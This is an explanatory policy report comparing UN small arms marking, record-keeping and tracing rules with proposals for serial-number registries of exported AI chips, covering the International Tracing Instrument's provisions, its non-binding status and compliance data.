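# Small arms marking and tracing as a precedent for tracking AI chips by serial number

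## What does tracing each item show that counting items does not?

Small arms tracing means using the number stamped on a gun to follow it through the records of its maker, sellers and owners to the point where it left legal possession. Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and rifles. Light weapons usually need a crew of two or three, and diplomats mostly treat both categories together. Since December 2005, the International Tracing Instrument, a UN agreement, has called on every member state to mark these weapons, keep records of them and help other states trace them. According to Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006), the mark and the weapon's physical features together identify the gun and the governments or companies that can help reconstruct its history.

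The same idea has come up in AI policy for AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill large data centers. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips since October 2022, above all to China, and its officials have had trouble learning where exported chips end up. One possible remedy is a chip registry, a database that links each chip's identifier to its current holder and location. Guns are a natural precedent because they are also portable, easy to resell and numbered at the factory.

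Most international reporting on the arms trade is much simpler than tracing. Governments publish how many items of a given category went from one country to another. The result is an aggregate register, which does not distinguish one rifle from another. A unit-level record, by contrast, lists a single item by its unique identifier.

### What the UN Register records

The main aggregate register for weapons is the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly set it up in 1991 to build confidence between states by having them publish their arms purchases. By 31 May each year, governments are supposed to report the previous calendar year's exports and imports in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) estimates that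 the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Most states send no report in any given year, and UNODA (2026) received 75 national reports in 2025 and 71 in 2024.

Small arms were added to the Register later than the seven main categories, and with weaker reporting terms. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the Secretary-General first invited states to report small arms in 2004 and that the UN placed them alongside the main categories in 2016. Reporting them is still voluntary, and the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 addresses only "those Member States in a position to do so". Since 2003, 105 states have reported small-arms transfers at least once.

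The form is a short table. Each row gives a category of weapon, the partner state and the number of items, with optional entries for the state of origin, any intermediate location, a description and comments. It has no column for serial numbers and no dedicated field for the end user, although Giezendanner and colleagues found seven states that volunteered end-user information every year for their small-arms transfers of 2020–2023.

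Since the exporter and the importer both fill in the form, anyone can lay the two reports side by side. The returns for 2015, which the United Nations (2016) published in an addendum to the Secretary-General's yearly report, allow this for Czechia's sales to Bulgaria:

| Category | Czechia: exported to Bulgaria | Bulgaria: imported from Czechia |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 7 | 7 |
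| Armoured combat vehicles | 183 | 182 |
| Rifles and carbines | 8 | 104 |
| Revolvers and pistols | no entry | 70 |
| Recoilless rifles | no entry | 6 |

Mismatches like those in the lower rows are normal and should not be read as evidence of smuggling. For the same year, Lithuania reported importing 459 rifles and carbines from Czechia, but Czechia reported exporting only 9. Bulgaria reported importing 1,146 pistols from Austria, whose long list of pistol exports includes no members of the European Union, so Austria probably left out all sales within the EU. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, compared the reports for 1997 and found that only 40 of 96 transfers between participating states matched, or 42 percent. It attributed the discrepancies to clerical mistakes, different readings of the categories and different national definitions of when a transfer takes place. The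 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has also found that some submissions are incomplete or wrong.

So a mismatch in the totals is weak evidence that anything went missing. In the top row of the table, two governments agree on 8,500 assault rifles. This is somewhat reassuring, but if both took the figure from the same contract, they would agree regardless of what was in the crates. Even two honest and careful counts would not show whether the rifles that arrived were the same ones that left.

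### Five hundred rifles

Suppose a factory ships 500 rifles with serial numbers 0001 to 0500. On the way, perhaps in a warehouse, someone replaces rifles 0471 to 0500 with 30 worn rifles from another source. The importing state's officers open the crates and count 500. The exporting government then reports 500 rifles exported to the UN Register, and the importing government reports 500 imported. The two figures match exactly, unlike most real pairs of reports in the Register.

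Now suppose the officers also record the serial number of every rifle and send in the list. The exporter's and importer's lists have 470 numbers in common. The 30 numbers that appear only on the exporter's list belong to the stolen rifles, and the 30 that appear only on the importer's list belong to the substitutes.

The arithmetic behind this is simple:

total exported − total imported = items that left and never arrived − items that arrived and never left

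If a thief takes 30 of the 500 rifles and puts 30 others in their place, the recorded and counted totals differ by 30 − 30 = 0. The difference would also be zero if he replaced all 500. If he took 30 and put back only 10, the totals would differ by 20, which understates the theft by a third. Comparing totals gives only the number of missing rifles minus the number of substitutes, but comparing lists of serial numbers gives both figures and identifies the missing rifles.

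Tracing each item also helps officials investigate clerical errors. If two totals differ by 96 carbines, an official can't tell which carbines to look for. Lists of serial numbers will surely contain many mistakes too, but if number 0483 is missing from a list, someone can look for that specific carbine.

The example assumes that the officers read the serial numbers from the guns instead of copying them from the packing list, and that the thief did not engrave the old numbers on the substitutes. If either assumption is false, the lists will match, as the totals did, despite the substitution.

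### Tracing and reconciliation

Serial numbers can serve two quite different procedures, and people who cite guns as a model for chips can easily run them together.

Tracing begins with one recovered item. Two years after the swap, police in a third country find rifle 0483 at a crime scene. They ask the maker's country about it, and its records show a shipment to the importing state, which has no record of 0483 arriving. The police now know roughly where the rifle left legal possession, which may be enough to open an investigation. They know nothing about the other 29 rifles unless the investigation finds them or someone else recovers them.

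Reconciliation means comparing complete lists from several record-holders, item by item, before anyone has recovered an item. In the example, it would have revealed all 30 missing rifles in the week of delivery.

Tracing requires much less of record-holders than reconciliation does. Each holder can keep its files private until someone asks about a particular gun. Reconciliation requires holders to hand over or otherwise compare their whole lists on a schedule, including records of the great majority of items, which have no problem. Companies and governments have reasons to dislike that, since a full list of serial numbers and holders also reveals a company's customers or an army's equipment.

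International practice with small arms is to trace them, as the UN's measure of progress shows. Its indicator for the goal of reducing illicit arms flows is the share of "seized, found or surrendered" weapons whose illicit origin or context the authorities have established. A weapon that nobody has found is left out of the calculation. Giezendanner and colleagues cite a UN study in which states reported at least 550,000 firearms seized in 2016–2017, and an analysis of data from 14 states that put the share with an established origin or context at 28 percent. They also complain that the UN has no single global source of usable data on illicit flows, which makes it hard to shift from reacting to these flows to preventing them.

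The arms precedent therefore provides a model for tracing, but the proposal for chips needs reconciliation. A government worried about a few thousand diverted accelerators does not want to wait until one turns up, especially since a diverted accelerator is likely to sit in a locked building for its whole working life. Police find guns because people carry them and use them in crimes, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a processor in a rack. Tracing and reconciliation both require unique marks and records that survive for years, and this is the part of the arms precedent that carries over to chips.

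### What counts as one chip

A rifle is an obvious unit. "One chip" is less obvious, because the word covers several objects, each inside the next.

The smallest unit is the die, the bare rectangle of silicon that a factory cuts from a finished wafer. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies and stacks of memory on a common base to make the packaged accelerator, which most people call a GPU. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two dies in each package, so a count of dies is twice the count of accelerators. Manufacturers mount the package on a board or module, and server makers commonly fit eight of these into one server. Nvidia also sells a larger design in which 72 accelerators fill a single rack and work much like one machine.

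These objects generally get their numbers at different times, and often from different firms. The chip maker writes an identifier permanently into the die's silicon during testing. A manufacturer gives the accelerator a serial number when it finishes the module, usually both on a label and in a form software can read. The server maker numbers the server at assembly, and whoever puts the rack together numbers the rack.

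A record of "8 units" could mean 8 accelerators, 64 if the units are eight-accelerator servers, or 576 if they are racks of 72. If an exporter records racks and a data center records accelerators, their counts will disagree even though neither has done anything wrong. More worryingly, records can still agree after the hardware has changed. If a buyer replaces the accelerators in a server with older ones, the server's own serial number still matches on every list, and the swap goes unnoticed just as it does when rifles are swapped inside a crate.

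The packaged accelerator seems to be the sensible unit to record, since it is normally the smallest part that someone can resell and use. Records of servers and racks would then need to list the accelerators inside and be updated when technicians replace failed modules. Otherwise, someone with only the original list couldn't tell a legitimate repair from an illicit swap.

### Three lists

Three parties could each keep a list of the chips that cross a border. The exporter knows which chips it shipped and to whom, and the importer knows which ones it received. The end site, the data center where the chips are installed and used, knows or can find out which ones are running there. The exporter and importer are mostly companies, whereas in the UN Register they are states. The end site has no counterpart on the UN form, which tracks a weapon only as far as the importing country.

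That third list is probably the most important. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) writes that smuggling typically starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, after which the goods pass through a complicated series of further transactions. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler used a newly created Malaysian shell company to buy them through a reseller. The chips went first to a data center in Malaysia, so that inspectors would find them there, and then to China. If all three parties had listed the chips' serial numbers on the day of the inspection, the lists would have matched. Only a later list from the end site, or a failure to produce one, could have shown that the chips were gone. Comparing the lists at delivery catches a swap in transit, but to catch diversion after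 delivery, somebody has to repeat the comparison for as long as the chips matter.

Governments want this information now because of export controls. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who held AI chips after export, so the department applied its controls regardless of the end user. Enforcement relied on exporters checking buyers' names against the Entity List, a roster of barred organizations that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. A smuggler could set up a new shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators could need years to expose it and add it to the list. If records were tied to the hardware, officials could still check them after a buyer changed its name.

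The other reason is more speculative. States might one day agree to limit the computing power they devote to AI, and CNAS already lists compliance with future international agreements among the things that on-chip security features could help verify. Suppose a state declares 100,000 accelerators under such an agreement, then moves 5,000 of them to a secret site. It could show inspectors another 5,000 twice, at two declared data centers in different weeks, and the total would still come to 100,000. A list of serial numbers would contain only 95,000 distinct numbers, with 5,000 of them appearing twice. But the inspected state would also control the data centers that supply the list, whereas police tracing a gun can usually assume that the office answering them has no stake in hiding it.

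## What does the International Tracing Instrument require?

The International Tracing Instrument (ITI), the United Nations' 2005 *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has 38 numbered paragraphs.

### Which weapons, and when they are illicit

The ITI applies to any "man-portable lethal weapon" that uses an explosive to fire a shot, bullet or other projectile, or that could readily be converted to do so. These weapons range from revolvers to portable anti-aircraft launchers and mortars with a calibre under 100 millimetres. Antiques are exempt. Each state decides what counts as an antique, but no weapon made after 1899 can qualify.

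The ITI does not cover ammunition. No paragraph explicitly excludes it, but the definition covers only weapons, so police who find only spent cartridges have nothing they can ask another state to trace under the ITI. Governments still argue about this. *Pushback to Pushback* (Bjertén, 2024) lists ammunition among the objections that kept delegates struggling until the last moments of the 2024 review conference on the Programme of Action, the UN's broader 2001 plan against the illicit small-arms trade. In the outcome document, published with the conference report (United Nations, 2024), states only took note of a voluntary framework for managing ammunition and called the framework "separate and distinct".

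A weapon is illicit if any one of five things is true:

- It is illicit under the law of the state where it turns up.
- Someone transferred it in breach of a Security Council arms embargo.
- It lacks the marks that the ITI requires.
- Someone made or assembled it without a licence.
- Someone transferred it without a licence.

Under the first ground, a rifle that was legal in every country it has passed through can become illicit when it crosses one more border. The third ground, oddly, entitles states to request traces of unmarked guns, which give an investigator the least information.

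The ITI defines tracing as the "systematic tracking" of an illicit weapon that has been found or seized, from its manufacture or importation "through the lines of supply" to the point at which it became illicit. An investigator who has recovered a gun therefore follows its records forward from manufacture or importation, rather than back from the recovery. The gun may have become illicit several owners and many years before the crime that brought it to police attention.

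### The mark

Each state chooses its own method of marking, such as stamping or laser engraving, but all marks must be on an exposed surface, visible without tools, easy to recognize, readable and durable. They must also be recoverable "as far as technically possible", meaning that a laboratory should have some chance of restoring a mark that someone has filed off.

The standard mark, applied at the factory, gives the name of the manufacturer, the country of manufacture and a serial number. States may instead "maintain" a unique mark that combines simple geometric symbols with a code of numbers or letters. The word "maintain" suggests that the drafters had existing national systems in mind. This alternative mark must let every other state recognize the country of manufacture, but it need not identify the manufacturer, so an officer who finds a triangle and six digits learns little more than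 which government to ask.

States only have to "encourage" manufacturers to add the year, model and calibre. This is a weakness, since two models can carry the same serial number. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the minimum an officer should identify for a successful trace: manufacturer, model, calibre, serial number and country of manufacture. The compulsory mark supplies three of the five, and the officer has to work out the model and calibre from the gun.

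Importing states should require a second mark that shows the country of import and, where possible, the year. This applies only "to the extent possible", but import marking is compulsory for states that have joined the UN Firearms Protocol, a separate treaty. Weapons imported temporarily for a lawful purpose are exempt, as are museum pieces. If a weapon arrives with no unique mark, the importing state must require one.

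The marking rules are looser for government weapons. States promised to ensure that all weapons their armed forces and police held in 2005 were "duly marked", but those marks need not meet the standard for marks applied at manufacture. If a government later transfers such a weapon permanently to civilians and its existing marks don't allow tracing, the government must add a mark identifying the country whose stocks it came from. Authorities who find an illicit weapon must either mark and record it or destroy it, and must store it securely until then.

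Under paragraph 10, the factory mark should go on an essential or structural part whose destruction would leave the gun permanently inoperable and impossible to reactivate, such as the frame or receiver. Both terms refer to the body that holds the working parts together, which is called a frame on a pistol and a receiver on a rifle. The idea is that a criminal who cuts out the number should ruin the gun. The ITI also encourages states to mark the barrel, slide or cylinder.

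### The records

The Instrument devotes only three paragraphs to record-keeping. States must ensure that "accurate and comprehensive" records exist for all marked small arms and light weapons in their territory. They should keep these records indefinitely if they can. Otherwise, they must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. A company that closes must give its records to the state, as national law provides.

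These minimums are short compared with the life of a gun, which can easily outlast them if kept dry and oiled. The first 20-year periods have already ended. For an import record made in December 2005, the month of adoption, the minimum expired in December 2025. A government that now discards that record has still met its commitment, as long as it could not reasonably have kept the record for longer.

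The text also does not specify which details a record must contain, what common format records should follow, or whether the state or the companies should hold them. A paper ledger in a gun shop can therefore satisfy it as well as a national database can.

### What one state owes another

A state may send a tracing request about any weapon found within its jurisdiction that it considers illicit. It must give the legal reason the weapon is illicit and, as far as possible, the circumstances in which it was found. It must also describe the weapon's marks, type and calibre, and explain how it intends to use the answer. The requesting state must then respect any limits the responding state sets, such as which officials may see the information. If its own law prevents it from guaranteeing confidentiality, it must say so when it makes the request.

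The state that receives the request must acknowledge it "within a reasonable time" and give a prompt and reliable response containing all the relevant information available to it. The ITI sets no deadline in days or months. The receiving state can ask for missing details, and it can delay its answer, restrict it or refuse outright on four grounds:

- Releasing the information would compromise an ongoing criminal investigation.
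- Releasing it would violate laws that protect confidential information.
- The requesting state cannot guarantee confidentiality.
- National security requires it, consistent with the UN Charter.

Each state writes its own confidentiality laws, so it can make the second ground as broad as it likes. The fourth, national security, is nearly as broad, since almost any question about an army's rifles involves it. Governments would probably not have agreed to answer questions about their armies' suppliers without exceptions like these. A state that uses one must give its reasons, and the requesting state may ask for clarification. After that there is no appeal, and no third party judges whether the reasons were good.

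If every state did what paragraph 11 requires, there would be complete national records of the world's marked small arms, which is most of what is needed to reconcile them. But no paragraph obliges states to compare their records, so an exporter's list and an importer's list could both be complete and accurate and still go uncompared for 20 years.

### One rifle through four countries

Suppose a factory in country A makes a rifle in 2008 and sells it in 2009 to a wholesaler in country B. In 2013 the wholesaler exports it under licence to a dealer in country C, who sells it to a security company there in 2014. Someone steals it from the company's storeroom, and the company does not report the theft. In October 2026, police in country D find the rifle in a smuggler's car.

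If country C followed the instrument when it imported the rifle in 2013, the rifle has an import mark as well as its factory marks, perhaps a small "C 2013" on the receiver. The police check their own national records and find nothing. They can also search iARMS, a database run by the international police organization Interpol, but no country has reported the rifle lost or stolen. D's national point of contact, an office that every state is supposed to designate, then writes to C. C's import record identifies the dealer, whose sales record identifies the security company. The company is the last recorded lawful holder, so the trace is finished without involving countries A or B. Detectives can then start asking what happened in the storeroom.

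Without the import mark, the only country named on the rifle is A, and D has to follow the whole chain:

| Question | Record that answers it | Who has it | Earliest year it may lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rifle, and when? | Manufacturing record, 2008 | Country A | 2038 |
| Who bought it from the factory? | Export record, 2009 | Country A | 2029 |
| Did it arrive, and who received it? | Import record, 2009 | Country B | 2029 |
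| Where did the wholesaler send it? | Export record, 2013 | Country B | 2033 |
| Who received it there? | Import record, 2013 | Country C | 2033 |
| Who bought it from the dealer? | Sales record, 2014 | Country C | 2034 |

The trace now takes six questions to three governments instead of two questions to one. If country B refuses on grounds of national security, or never replies, the trace stops at the wholesaler. The police in D will then believe that the rifle was diverted in B, although the wholesaler sold it with a proper licence. Country C has the records D needs, but nothing on the rifle or in A's reply gives D a reason to ask C. An import mark lets an investigator skip every earlier country in the chain, so the trace doesn't depend on records those countries have lost or would prefer not to share.

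A trace can also fail because too much time has passed. If the police find the same rifle in 2031, A may have discarded its export record two years earlier. The manufacturing record would still prove that the factory made the rifle, but unless it also names the buyer, the trace could go no further. With the import mark, C could still answer a trace request. The last row of the table is also less certain than it looks, because the ITI does not explicitly mention domestic sales. "Comprehensive" records presumably include them, but national law determines what a dealer must record.

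All of this assumes that the officer in D described the rifle correctly. Nicolin and colleagues report an estimate, from a single interview, that 20 to 40 percent of international trace requests misidentify the weapon or leave something out. The estimate is rough, but the mistakes are plausible. Officers read the letter I as the number 1, or copy the wrong number from the metal. Clear photographs of the marks help because an expert in the other country can correct the request before searching for the rifle.

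### Which part is the gun?

The trace also relied on the assumption that a single number identified the rifle. The negotiators in 2005 had in mind a metal weapon with a fixed design, and two trends have since made that assumption less reliable.

Many pistols now have frames made of polymer, which is lighter and cheaper than metal. A number cut directly into polymer wears away faster, is easier to remove and is sometimes impossible to recover, so most manufacturers, perhaps all, have stopped marking the polymer itself. Some embed a small metal plate in the frame and engrave the number on it. In principle, prying out the plate should destroy part of the frame, but Nicolin and colleagues found several cases where people had removed it without critically damaging the weapon. Such a gun fails the test in paragraph 10. Other manufacturers cut a window in the polymer to show a number on the metal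 underneath. Laboratories can recover that number more easily, but it belongs to an internal part rather than the frame, so officials in different countries may disagree about which component they have recorded. Plates and windows are also small, which can leave no room for an import mark.

The other trend is modular design. A modular weapon has a core component and parts that the owner can swap to change the barrel, configuration or calibre. The best-known example is the AR-15 rifle, whose receiver has an upper and a lower piece. Many companies sell compatible parts.

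This undermines paragraph 10's test, because if the owner can replace every major part, destroying one disables the rifle only until a new part arrives. States and manufacturers instead designate one part as the primary marking component, whose number goes into the records, but they do not all designate the same part. If one country numbers and controls only lower receivers and another only upper receivers, a buyer could get an unmarked upper from the first and an unmarked lower from the second, and assemble a working rifle with no number on it.

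Nicolin and colleagues show a similar case involving a pistol, a SIG Sauer P250 from the scene of a homicide. Its builder had to make only the fire control unit, the metal block that contains the firing mechanism, and could buy the other parts, which were factory-made, unregulated and unmarked.

Even an honest owner can make a rifle harder to trace by replacing its parts. The rifle may then show two or three serial numbers, and a trace of the wrong one fails if the national database contains only primary numbers. Recording every numbered part would solve this, but it would multiply the work for offices that often struggle to keep one accurate record per gun. An easier option is to put "(1)" before the primary number and "(2)" and so on before the others, so that an officer knows which one to send. Nicolin and colleagues also suggest that all companies making parts for a given model follow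 the same marking rules, which the country of the original manufacturer could set.

States have discussed these problems at UN meetings for more than a decade and have settled very little. At a 2015 meeting, government experts recommended metal plates for polymer frames. In the United Nations' *BMS7 Final Outcome Document* (2021), states recognized that modular and polymer weapons had implications for the ITI and "should be addressed". At the 2024 review conference, states went a little further and resolved to name in national law, "as appropriate", the components that need a unique mark, and to "work towards a shared understanding" of what an essential component is. So they had not yet agreed on what paragraph 10 means for these weapons. They also set up a technical expert group to draft recommendations by consensus, for adoption in 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

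That group first met in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026. According to an unofficial machine transcript from the United Nations (2026), its chair reported that delegates had discussed the ITI's lack of formal definitions for modular and polymer weapons. Some states wanted to require manufacturers to designate the primary component, and only that component's number would generate a record in national databases. Delegates disagreed about whether numbers on other parts are useful. The chair presented this as his own summary, not an agreed position. The group will not convene again until 2028, though it may hold informal talks before then.

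An Interpol officer told the group, in a session that the United Nations (2026) also transcribed, that the latest version of Interpol's iARMS database can record and trace individual parts. Police could then get a lead from a barrel or slide even when the frame has no number. But if states record only the primary component, police will often find no entry for the other parts.

### The same duties applied to accelerators

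No agreement like the ITI exists for AI accelerators, so the right-hand column below lists the closest equivalent, either an engineering practice or a rule in US export law, where one exists. Marking is well covered because manufacturers have their own commercial reasons to number what they sell. Most of the gaps are in the duties of importing states and the duty to answer a foreign government.

| ITI duty | Paragraph | Nearest equivalent for an accelerator |
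|---|---|---|
| Mark each weapon at manufacture with maker, country and serial number | 8(a) | Makers write an identifier into the die and give the finished module a serial number, by commercial practice and not under any international rule. |
| Make marks readable without tools | 7 | The printed label qualifies. Reading the identifier in the silicon takes power and software. |
| Mark a part that the weapon cannot work without | 10 | The identifier in the die qualifies, but a package with two dies needs a rule on which one counts. |
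| Mark other parts where appropriate | 10 | Boards, servers and racks have their own serial numbers, which help only if records link them to the accelerators inside. |
| Add a mark on import | 8(b) | None. An entry in a chip registry could show the country and year without anyone touching the chip. |
| Add a mark when weapons leave government stocks for civilian use | 8(c) | None. A registry could require a new entry whenever a government sells off used accelerators. |
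| Mark and record illicit weapons, or destroy them | 9 | Authorities can seize smuggled chips, but no international rule requires them to record the identifiers. |
| Keep manufacturing records for 30 years and others for 20 | 12 | US export rules require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, which may cover most of a chip's useful life. |
| Pass a closed company's records to the state | 13 | No dedicated rule. The need would be greatest for short-lived resellers and shell companies. |
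| Name a national point of contact | 25 | Export-control agencies such as BIS could do the job, but no agreement gives it to them. |
| Answer other states' tracing requests | 18–20 | None. BIS can question US exporters, but its reach over a foreign data center is much weaker. |
| Give reasons for any refusal | 22–23 | None. Companies and governments would probably cite trade secrets and national security, much as they can for guns. |

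## Why is the instrument not legally binding, and has that weakened it?

Most of the governments that took a position in the talks on the International Tracing Instrument wanted a treaty. On the last evening, they settled for a political agreement that is not legally binding, because a few states, above all the United States, would not accept a treaty and the majority wanted to keep deciding small-arms questions by consensus.

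### From feasibility study to negotiation

France and Switzerland had been promoting international rules on marking and tracing since early 2000. At the July 2001 UN conference that produced the Programme of Action, many delegations wanted to recommend negotiations on a legally binding tracing agreement. According to Small Arms Survey, the delegations agreed in the final text only to ask the UN to study whether a tracing instrument was feasible, and they did not mention its legal form.

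A group of governmental experts did that study over three meetings between July 2002 and June 2003. They agreed unanimously that an instrument was desirable and feasible, but some would not recommend making it legally binding, so their report left its form to the negotiators. In December 2003 the General Assembly set up a working group, open to all member states, and copied the experts' wording on this point into its mandate. The mandate also left open whether the talks should cover ammunition. The group had six weeks of meetings to settle these two questions, which were its hardest.

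Anton Thalmann, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the three two-week sessions, held in June 2004, January–February 2005 and June 2005. The United States announced its opposition to a treaty at the first session and repeated it throughout. Egypt, Israel and Japan also preferred a political text, but said so more hesitantly. The European Union and ten associated states, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa wanted a treaty. Nobody called a vote, so it is impossible to know how many other governments opposed a treaty but left the United States to object.

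Supporters of a treaty argued that only a legally binding text would make states comply, and that some governments needed one to change their own laws. Opponents replied that a treaty would take years to enter into force and would bind only the states that ratified it, whereas a political text would apply at once to every UN member, including every producer of small arms. They also predicted that governments would promise less if the promises were legally binding. As far as the Small Arms Survey could tell, these arguments changed few minds.

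### The last evening

At the final session Thalmann asked four countries to broker compromises: Belgium on import marking, Brazil on the definition of small arms, India on legal form and South Africa on ammunition. By 16 June, the day before the group's mandate ran out, only the definition was close to agreement. That evening he circulated a package of proposals on every open question except legal form.

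The next morning most states still wanted a treaty, but one state said it could not accept that. Late that night the group agreed by consensus on how to handle import marking and ammunition, on the remaining paragraphs, and on making the instrument political rather than legally binding. According to Small Arms Survey, supporters of a treaty conceded in order to protect what they had already won in the text and to preserve the habit of consensus in UN small-arms talks.

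Supporters of a stronger instrument had won a fair amount. Several states had tried and failed to restrict it to weapons built to military specifications, which would have excluded most civilian guns. The experts of 2003 had recommended import marking only "if necessary". The final wording, "to the extent possible", is somewhat stronger, and many governments had at first been unwilling to accept that much because they were worried about the cost.

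The most important item left out was ammunition. The EU wanted to include it, the United States did not, and most other delegations sided with one of them. Opponents pointed out that the mandate never mentioned ammunition. Supporters replied that the mandate covered it by implication, because a UN panel had counted ammunition as part of "small arms and light weapons" in 1997. The supporters' position was weak in practice because the experts of 2002–03 had not studied how to mark ammunition, which raises different technical problems from marking guns. In the final hours, supporters accepted a recommendation that the UN address ammunition in a separate process, plus a vague line in the preamble about dealing with "all aspects" of illicit small arms together. According to UNODA, states did not adopt the voluntary framework on ammunition until 2023.

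The General Assembly adopted the tracing instrument on 8 December 2005. Its last paragraph lets the review conferences of the Programme of Action consider its "future development", which could include turning it into a treaty. There have been four such conferences, and the instrument is still not legally binding.

### The treaty that already existed

The UN Firearms Protocol, which the General Assembly adopted a few weeks before the 2001 conference, is legally binding on the states that join it, so it gives some idea of what supporters of a treaty might have obtained.

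The Protocol covers barrelled firearms that one person can carry, along with their parts and ammunition. It therefore excludes weapons fired from a tube or rail, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, and it exempts many transfers involving governments. The ITI covers those weapons and transfers but not ammunition.

The opponents' warnings about delay and coverage proved correct for the Protocol. It needed forty ratifications and entered into force only on 3 July 2005, about two weeks after the tracing talks ended. More than 120 states have now joined, but Russia and the United States have not, and China did so only at the end of 2023. The American absence is the most serious, since Giezendanner and colleagues rank the United States first among exporters by value for 2019–2024 and attribute to it 46 percent of all reported imports of small arms, parts and ammunition. The Protocol's requirement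 to mark imported guns therefore does not bind the United States, although US law requires importers to mark them anyway.

The prediction that legally binding commitments would be more modest is less well supported. The Protocol, which is binding, fits the prediction on record-keeping, since it requires states to keep records for only ten years, compared with 20 or 30 under the ITI. But the Protocol is stricter than the ITI on import marking.

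### Who reports, marks and answers

Most information about compliance comes from the states themselves, which send the UN a national report every two years. A disarmament official summarized the latest reports in June 2026, at a meeting the UN transcribed by machine. Conflict Armament Research, an investigative organization, documents weapons in war zones and asks governments, manufacturers and dealers where the weapons came from. Its paper *A Case For Tracing* provides an outside check on the states' reports.

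| Measure | Result | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| States filing a national report | 83 of 193 (43%) | 2026 | UN count |
| Reporting states that mark government-owned weapons | 89% | 2026 | States' own answers |
| States with tracing procedures | 69 | 2026 | States' own answers |
| International trace requests that got a response | 1,419 of 1,740 (82%) | 2022–2023 | Records of 21 states |
| International trace requests that led to a match | 1,086 of 1,740 (62%) | 2022–2023 | Records of 21 states |
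| International trace requests that led to a match | 47% | 2025 | States that report tracing data |
| Conflict Armament Research's requests that got a formal response | 1,238 of 3,087 (40%) | 2015–2019 | Its own records |

The number of national reports the UN received fell from a peak of 120 in 2018 to 100 in 2024 and 83 in 2026, which makes some of the reported progress hard to interpret. The share of reporting states that mark government-owned weapons rose from 81 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2026, and an official called this one of the clearest achievements of international assistance. But the number of states reporting that they mark these weapons fell from 81 to about 74. The percentage could have risen simply because states that don't mark their weapons stopped reporting.

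The official gave no figure for import marking, the duty that negotiators had argued over until the last night. The 89 percent figure does not show how many states require it, because a state that marks its army's rifles may not require importers to mark the guns they bring in.

The figures on trace requests look better, but they come from very few countries. UNODA attributes the high success rate of 2022–2023 mainly to efficient tracing operations in Jamaica and Burkina Faso. For 2026, only 22 countries supplied any tracing data. The official called a rise in the match rate from 42 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 an improvement, but both rates are well below the earlier 62 percent. In some categories the match rate was 6 percent. Different states may have reported each time, and the number of requests issued grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, so it is hard to say whether tracing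 improved or worsened.

The Sustainable Development Goal indicator on traced weapons can't settle whether the instrument's non-binding status has weakened it, because it reveals little about whether governments answer each other's tracing requests. The United Nations' *Indicator 16.4.2* (2024) requires only that a weapon's origin or context be established, which police can often do without contacting another country. In national reports for 2022–2023, states said they had collected 860,000 weapons and traced 41 percent of them, or about 350,000, yet the 21 states that kept count recorded only 1,740 international requests. Even allowing for states that kept no count, most of that tracing was probably domestic. Many countries have no figure, including some with ample statistical capacity, such as South Korea, whose statistics office, KOSTAT, lists the indicator as "data unavailable".

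Conflict Armament Research's 40 percent is the most independent number in the table, but it measures how often governments and companies answer when nothing obliges them to, not compliance with the ITI. The ITI obliges states to answer other states, and Conflict Armament Research is a private organization. It also writes to companies, which have no duties under the ITI. The Council of the European Union's *Project in support of a global reporting mechanism on illicit conventional arms* (2026), which sets out the next phase of EU support for the work, says that recipients respond entirely at their own discretion. Seven European states answered more than 95 percent of the time.

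### Would a treaty have done better?

The case for a non-binding instrument is that it brought in every UN member at once. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the same rules on marking and answering requests in December 2005, and no parliament had to ratify them. States have also kept talking. The United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026), a transcript of the session that opened the June 2026 meeting, records the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying that consensus on these instruments had prevailed while other disarmament talks were gridlocked. That consensus came under strain within days. Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), by a volunteer who attended, recounts that the United States and Iran held up the final document over what both called gendered language. Iran also objected to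 passages on maritime issues. Neither objection had much to do with tracing guns, and the dispute was still open when the volunteer wrote.

The case against a non-binding instrument is that a government that ignores a trace request breaks no law, and the requesting government can only ask again. Under the Firearms Protocol, a party can take a dispute to arbitration and, if the two sides cannot organize it, to the International Court of Justice, unless the other party opted out when it joined. A state probably wouldn't do this over one pistol, but it might after years of unanswered requests. At present, the closest thing to a penalty for not responding is publicity. When a state does not answer Conflict Armament Research, the organization's EU-funded reports must say so and add that it therefore cannot judge whether the transfer was legal.

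The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which has regulated international transfers of conventional weapons since December 2014, provides one test of the two readings because it obliges its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition that monitors the treaty, found that 68 percent of parties had filed a report for 2024 by the coalition's cut-off date, compared with the 43 percent of states that reported on the Programme of Action and the ITI. But the numbers of reports are similar. The ATT Secretariat's *Status of Reporting* counts 77 treaty reports for 2024, and states submitted 83 reports on the political instruments in 2026. The treaty's higher percentage may just reflect who joined, since governments that don't intend to report have little reason to ratify. Reporting under the treaty also doesn't always inform the public, since states kept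 31 percent of the reports for 2024 confidential, compared with 8 percent for 2015.

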